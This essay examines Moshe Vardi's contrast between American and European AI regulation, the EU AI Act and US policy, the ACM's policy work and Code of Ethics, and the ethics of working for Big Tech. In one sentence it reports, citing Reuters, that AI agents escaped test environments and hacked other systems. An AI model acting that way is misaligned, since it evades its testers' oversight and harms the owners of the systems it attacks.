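In his 2022 slides, Vardi describes American regulation as "technology specific" and European regulation as "societal-impact specific". He does not elaborate there, but San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by city agencies illustrates the first approach because it restricts a particular technology. A European-style rule would depend on how the technology affects people, so it would treat a camera that unlocks a phone differently from one that follows a crowd. Vardi does not discuss the EU AI Act or any particular American AI bill in the slides, the Steffen interview or the Shapira debate, so the contrast shows how he saw the two systems in 2022, not which of their current laws he supports.

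The core of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, fits his description well. It sorts uses of AI by risk. Since February 2025 it has banned a few, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly have to be disclosed, and most other software has no new duties.

A software version of Fluffy would fall under the Act's strictest parts. The Act forbids using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. If the program also used other evidence, it would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. But the maker could generally certify its own compliance, without an outside auditor. Europe's law therefore requires less than Vardi's 2019 proposal on this point, where his proposal is most specific.

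One part of the Act doesn't fit his contrast. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties regulate a technology, since they apply before anyone knows what the model will be used for.

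Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this newer part by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research may protect the companies. By contrast, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the duties for high-risk uses, which were originally due to start in August 2026. For uses such as policing and credit, they could start as late as December 2027 under the proposal.

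The United States doesn't fully match Vardi's description either. It has had impact-based law for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, whether a bank manager or a neural network makes the decision. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions about jobs, loans and housing that looks much like European regulation, but later postponed it. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models is closer to Vardi's description. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

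Colorado and Brussels probably hesitated for similar reasons. An impact-based rule applies to every bank, hospital and employer that uses AI for an important decision, and all of them can complain to their representatives, while a rule about the largest models applies to only a handful of companies. Rules about technology are easier to pass and to check, but they may do little for the prisoner or the loan applicant, whose case often depends on a small, simple program.

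The US government has mostly acted without new legislation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the voluntary framework works as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

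Vardi's claim to Shapira that there was "no regulation" was too strong even then, because state laws already existed, and it is less accurate today. But officials are deciding case by case, under rules the public cannot read, which is hardly the regulation Vardi has been asking for. He wants democratic institutions to decide what technology should be for.

Bills in Congress would go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The proposal, which has not become law, attempts the definitions missing from Vardi's call to slow down, and these are already its most disputed feature. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would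 criminalize today's AI.

### Europe's competitiveness

Critics say Europe's rules have kept it from developing a technology industry. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the European Commission that regulation hampers European technology companies, especially small ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps may have been worthless or harmful, but probably not all.

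Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the main reply in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). Bradford blames Europe's lag on other causes, including a market divided by national laws and languages, too little investment capital, harsh bankruptcy rules and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Draghi also stresses the divided market and the lack of capital. The dates support Bradford, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were far ahead of their European rivals years before the GDPR took effect in 2018. American companies must also follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe, so Europeans don't bear its costs alone. Europe has probably lost some young companies to regulation, but repealing the rules would not produce a European company comparable to Google.

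## What Vardi asks of the ACM and of computing professionals

Legislators who write rules for AI need advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies that would have to follow the rules. As a professional society, the ACM can give advice that doesn't come from one employer, and it has committees to do so. Since 2018 Vardi has pressed it to do more, and he has recently begun to ask more of the people who write the software.

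### The ACM's policy committees and Code of Ethics

The ACM formed its Technology Policy Council in 2019 to coordinate its policy work around the world. The council's volunteer US committee advises Congress, the administration and the courts on subjects such as privacy, voting and algorithmic accountability. ACM describes this work as "entirely non-partisan and apolitical". The council also publishes TechBriefs, short reports on individual technologies that are meant to inform policymakers rather than advocate a policy.

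The US committee does sometimes make recommendations. In June 2020 it called on companies and governments to immediately suspend facial recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's legal and human rights, because the results too often showed racial and gender bias. The ACM was following IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which had each limited their own sales of the technology earlier that month. That year the committee also joined an open letter asking state officials not to use internet voting.

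In October 2022 the ACM published nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. Under one, people should be able to question a decision informed by an algorithm and seek redress. Another would hold organizations accountable for such decisions even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithm works. These two principles would help a prisoner facing Fluffy more than the audit Vardi proposed in 2019, but neither binds anyone until a legislature adopts it.

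Vardi cites a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM in which James Larus of EPFL in Switzerland and Chris Hankin of Imperial College London argued openly for regulating automated decision systems. They expected these systems to spare people tedious work, improve some decisions and open new markets, but warned of lost jobs, accidents and confusion over "what it means to be human". They wrote that, from a European perspective, this was a strong argument for governments to regulate such systems more actively. The article drew on a report by the ACM's European policy committee and Informatics Europe, an association of computer science departments, so it is closer to an ACM position than any of Vardi's columns.

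Vardi's columns are his own opinions, and he does not speak for these committees. He was not on the council's first membership list or among the US committee's leaders in about 2020. The July 2026 masthead of Communications of the ACM (2026) lists him only as a senior editor, and lists Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews as the council's co-chairs. He has, however, helped lead two temporary ACM task forces, one on offshoring and one on social responsibility.

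The ACM's Code of Ethics matters more to his argument than its committees do. The ACM revised the Code in 2018, for the first time since 1992. Communications of the ACM explained that computers had since moved into pacemakers and insulin pumps, and now helped decide who gets a tax audit or a heart transplant. The Code begins with the principle that computing professionals should consider the wider effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". Under the Code, they may also need to blow the whistle if their leaders ignore a serious risk. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the Code, but this is a mild threat because, unlike a doctor who loses a license, an expelled member can keep writing software.

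### What he wants from the ACM

Vardi's model is Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in the early 1980s and dissolved in 2013. He traces it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. CPSR argued that nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for such a shield, and it later took up other subjects. In a January 2018 column named after CPSR, Vardi wrote that the ACM should be more active on social responsibility. The ACM already had policy committees and a code of ethics, but he thought these efforts were scattered and wanted a central group to lead them. Some readers took up the idea in a letter to Communications of the ACM, urging the ACM's US policy body to study the technology behind American elections.

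The ACM's leaders asked Vardi to convene a task force, and he presented its recommendations to them in April 2019. He writes in his 2022 column *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members* that they responded with "a thundering silence". He compares this with the Future of Computing Academy, which the ACM launched with great publicity in 2017 to involve younger professionals and quietly closed in 2021. He thinks that in both cases the leaders wanted change but did not want to change. The column gives only his side and doesn't list the recommendations, so it is hard to tell whether the leaders were wrong to ignore them.

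"ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior", from March 2022, discusses the ACM's corporate funding and its awards. Google pays for the $1 million prize that comes with the Turing Award. Apart from the conference that suspended Google's sponsorship, Vardi had seen practically no serious discussion within the ACM of its relationship with surveillance-capitalism companies. He also questioned a new rule that people who nominate or endorse a candidate for an ACM award must attest that, as far as they know, the candidate has never violated the Code of Ethics. He asked how that rule applies to someone who runs a technology company.

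John Hennessy shared the 2017 Turing Award for his work on processor design, and he became chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, shortly before the ACM announced the award. If Google's business model fails the Code's test, as Vardi believes, a nominator today might have to rule out Alphabet's chairman despite that work. Vardi asks for "difficult and nuanced conversations" but doesn't say whether he would go that far. Turning down Google's prize money would be much simpler, and the ACM could do it alone, but Vardi doesn't ask for that in the column either.

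*Who Is Responsible Around Here?* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) discusses ChatGPT, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an ACM policy statement. Vardi wants people to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and computing professionals to accept responsibility themselves, starting with the ACM. In *ACM for the Public Good*, in May 2023, he asked the association to dedicate itself to the public good.

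The ACM was then working on a long-term plan called ACM 4.0. According to the president's outline in Communications of the ACM, one of the plan's ten task forces would look into how the Code of Ethics, which applies to individuals, might become relevant to companies. That would partly address Vardi's question about executives. But if adoption were voluntary, the Code would become another example of the self-governance he distrusts.

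"Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?", from July 2024, starts with a survey of thousands of AI researchers. Many worried about false information, authoritarian control, inequality and human extinction. They disagreed about whether AI should advance faster or slower, but broadly agreed that research on reducing its risks deserved higher priority. Vardi then searched the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for the word "risk". He found it only in a warning that papers that broke the rules "risk being removed without consideration". This search is a poor test of whether the conference takes AI's risks seriously, because the same call listed safety among its topics. Vardi also notes that NeurIPS has a code of ethics and may send papers to an ethics review.

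Vardi's main argument in that column is better. He says individual researchers can't fix the direction of AI, any more than individuals can fix the climate, and the field is too fragmented to act together. AI has several rival societies, and the ACM "lost" the subject many years ago. He would like one of the professional societies to convene a conversation about the future of AI across the whole field. Two readers replied in Communications of the ACM. Norberto Patrignani, a former CPSR member who sits on the ACM's ethics committee, wanted to restart CPSR and offered to help. The other reader disagreed that AI had improved much, and compared the chatbots of the time to Eliza, a simple program that fooled people in the 1960s. That objection looks weaker now, since two years later Vardi was writing about coding agents that had changed his profession.

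In *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* (2025), Vardi blamed the crisis on the dominance of industry, cuts in federal research funding and the declining appeal of academic careers. "Whither Computing?", from July 2026, begins with 20 doctoral students who were wondering whether they had been right to choose computer science. They were also uneasy about joining an industry that the public increasingly sees as evil. Senior developers tell Vardi that AI tools make them much more productive, but he asks how anyone will become a senior developer if the junior jobs disappear. He asks the ACM's new leaders for "a deep conversation" about what it now means to advance computing as a science and a profession.

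Vardi wants to model this conversation on the ACM's offshoring study of 2005–2006. That task force could collect evidence on a factual question, whether programming jobs were leaving the United States. "What does it mean to advance computing?" is much vaguer, and a committee could discuss it for years. The effect of AI on junior programming jobs would be a closer match to the offshoring study. "Whither Computing?" also never mentions regulation. In the 2022, 2024 and 2026 columns, Vardi asks the ACM to talk about its responsibilities but does not ask it to support any particular law, although he thinks law is the remedy.

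### Whether the ACM could do it

Other people who know the ACM well share Vardi's frustration. Larus, now editor-in-chief of the magazine, wrote in the same July 2026 issue that the ACM rarely takes positions on important topics and that its few published opinions, one of which he helped write, have not influenced public debate. He had not seen it mentioned in the recent arguments about AI. Andrew Chien, who edited the magazine between Vardi and Larus, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he also wants the ACM to engage policymakers on "the tough, controversial issues".

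Larus thinks the ACM has become a publisher. By his figures, membership fees brought in $1.4 million of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, while its digital library of research papers brought in $19.3 million. The ACM therefore has little financial reason to please its members. Vardi has described the ACM as "embedded" with technology companies, but it doesn't seem to depend on them for most of its income, since university libraries are the main customers for research papers. It could probably displease a company such as Google without serious financial harm.

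*Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, questions whether the ACM is in a position to lead. It argues that the ACM has not been a true professional society for a long time, because it holds no annual meeting for the whole field and shares its role with several other organizations. The Computing Research Association, for instance, takes the lead on research and brings together the heads of computer science departments.

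The ACM also has a decent argument for caution. Its roughly 100,000 members disagree about politics, and many work for the companies Vardi criticizes. If it campaigned against targeted advertising, some legislators would stop treating its advice on voting machines as neutral. CPSR avoided part of this problem in its first campaign by arguing about whether the software would work, which its members knew better than politicians did. The ACM could do the same with AI, for example by telling legislators which proposed audits can detect unfairness.

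The ACM has started to bring people together by announcing an AI Leadership Summit for August 30 to September 2, 2026, with researchers, companies and policymakers on the program and governance among the subjects. This is close to the meeting Vardi called for in 2024, though a few days of keynotes and panels do not mean the field has agreed on what to do. The ACM also has a new chief executive, Alison Derbenwick Miller, who took over on August 3, and a new president, Elisa Bertino (ACM, 2026).

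### How he changed his mind about ethics

In January 2019, when others said that computing had an ethical crisis, Vardi was "dubious of the diagnosis", according to the summary in Communications of the ACM. By March he was calling surveillance capitalism unethical. In March 2022 he applied the ACM's Code of Ethics to surveillance capitalism and concluded that it would be extremely difficult to argue that it supports the public good. In his 2023 paper on ethical technologists, he added that we should expect ethical behavior from people, not from corporations or machines.

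If the business is unethical and people should act ethically, is it ethical to work there? Vardi asked this in "I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis", published online in December 2024 and in the January 2025 issue. The column is less of a reversal than its title suggests. Vardi still believes he was right to call for laws, but he now thinks computing also has an ethics crisis. He attributes the change to his growing anxiety about the harms he had been writing about for five years.

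Vardi doesn't condemn everyone who works for a technology company. When asked whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, he thinks the only reasonable answer is "It depends." People have to balance their own interests against those of others, he writes, and profit can serve the public good but isn't guaranteed to. He gives Big Tobacco as an extreme case, and thinks most people would agree that working for it is unethical.

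He then considers Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. Citing *Wired*, he says the company skirted regulations, dismissed safety problems and had a workplace full of sexual harassment. Many employees knew about the misconduct and stayed, though many others didn't know. In 2022 a whistleblower gave *The Guardian* more than 124,000 of the company's files.

The two examples raise different problems. A cigarette kills people when they use it as intended, so a conscientious tobacco engineer can do little but leave. Uber's product was a taxi ride, and Vardi objects mostly to how managers ran the company. An engineer there could have stayed to work on safety, or left and still made a difference. Susan Fowler, an engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber in February 2017, after leaving the company, and Kalanick resigned that June. Uber is also an odd example for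 Vardi because he usually complains about companies that cause harm legally, and Uber was often accused of breaking the rules.

Vardi doesn't work out what "it depends" depends on, so his column is more useful as a prompt for reflection than as career advice. The examples suggest a few factors, such as how harmful the product is, what the employee knows and whether staying could improve matters. Someone who designs Facebook's advertising system would bear more responsibility than someone who fixes security holes there.

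Vardi's evidence for a crisis is thin. He believes that "by and large" Big Tech workers are not asking themselves hard questions, but he gives no survey or other data. He explains their silence with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. This may well be true of many people, but it is also convenient for Vardi, because it lets him discount any employee who disagrees. The reader who wrote to object after 17 years at Google had presumably thought about the question. Sinclair's remark also applies to universities, since Vardi told Communications of the ACM that many academics get funding from these companies and that many of his students go to work for them.

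### Individual duty and the case for law

Vardi's new position, that a company's employees should be ethical, seems to conflict with his old one, that ethics can't restrain the company. His 2023 answer is that corporations pursue profit while people can have consciences. But Google's founders are people, and Vardi didn't expect his hypothetical ethics boot camp to change them. If ethics won't influence the founders, it is not obvious why it should influence Google's engineers, who have less power and need the salary.

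The two positions are still compatible, because Vardi can say that engineers should refuse harmful work and also expect most of them not to. Similarly, people ought not to drive drunk, and we have laws against it because some of them will. Employees can also use their position to help bring about the laws he wants, as Frances Haugen did in 2021 when she took Facebook's internal documents to Congress and asked it to regulate the company.

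Employees have occasionally restrained a company without a law. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. So ethics had more effect on a profitable company than Vardi's 2019 argument would suggest. But Google needed no one's permission to withdraw the promise, which it did in February 2025, and a law would have been harder to undo.

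Vardi's favorite example of careful choice about technology is the Amish, whose elders ask how a new technology will affect the community before they allow it. He says that computing should learn from them. By his account, they reject cars because cars take people too far from home, and accept cellphones, which help people talk to each other, but not smartphones. An engineer at Meta can ask the same question about a new product, but unlike the elders, she can't decide for everyone else.

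Engineers' influence may also be shrinking. Google's engineers could protest in 2018 partly because they were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. In "Whither Computing?" Vardi writes that technology companies are laying off developers by the tens of thousands while AI takes over more of the coding. Engineers who fear for their jobs have less power to refuse an assignment, and their employers have less reason to care if they quit.
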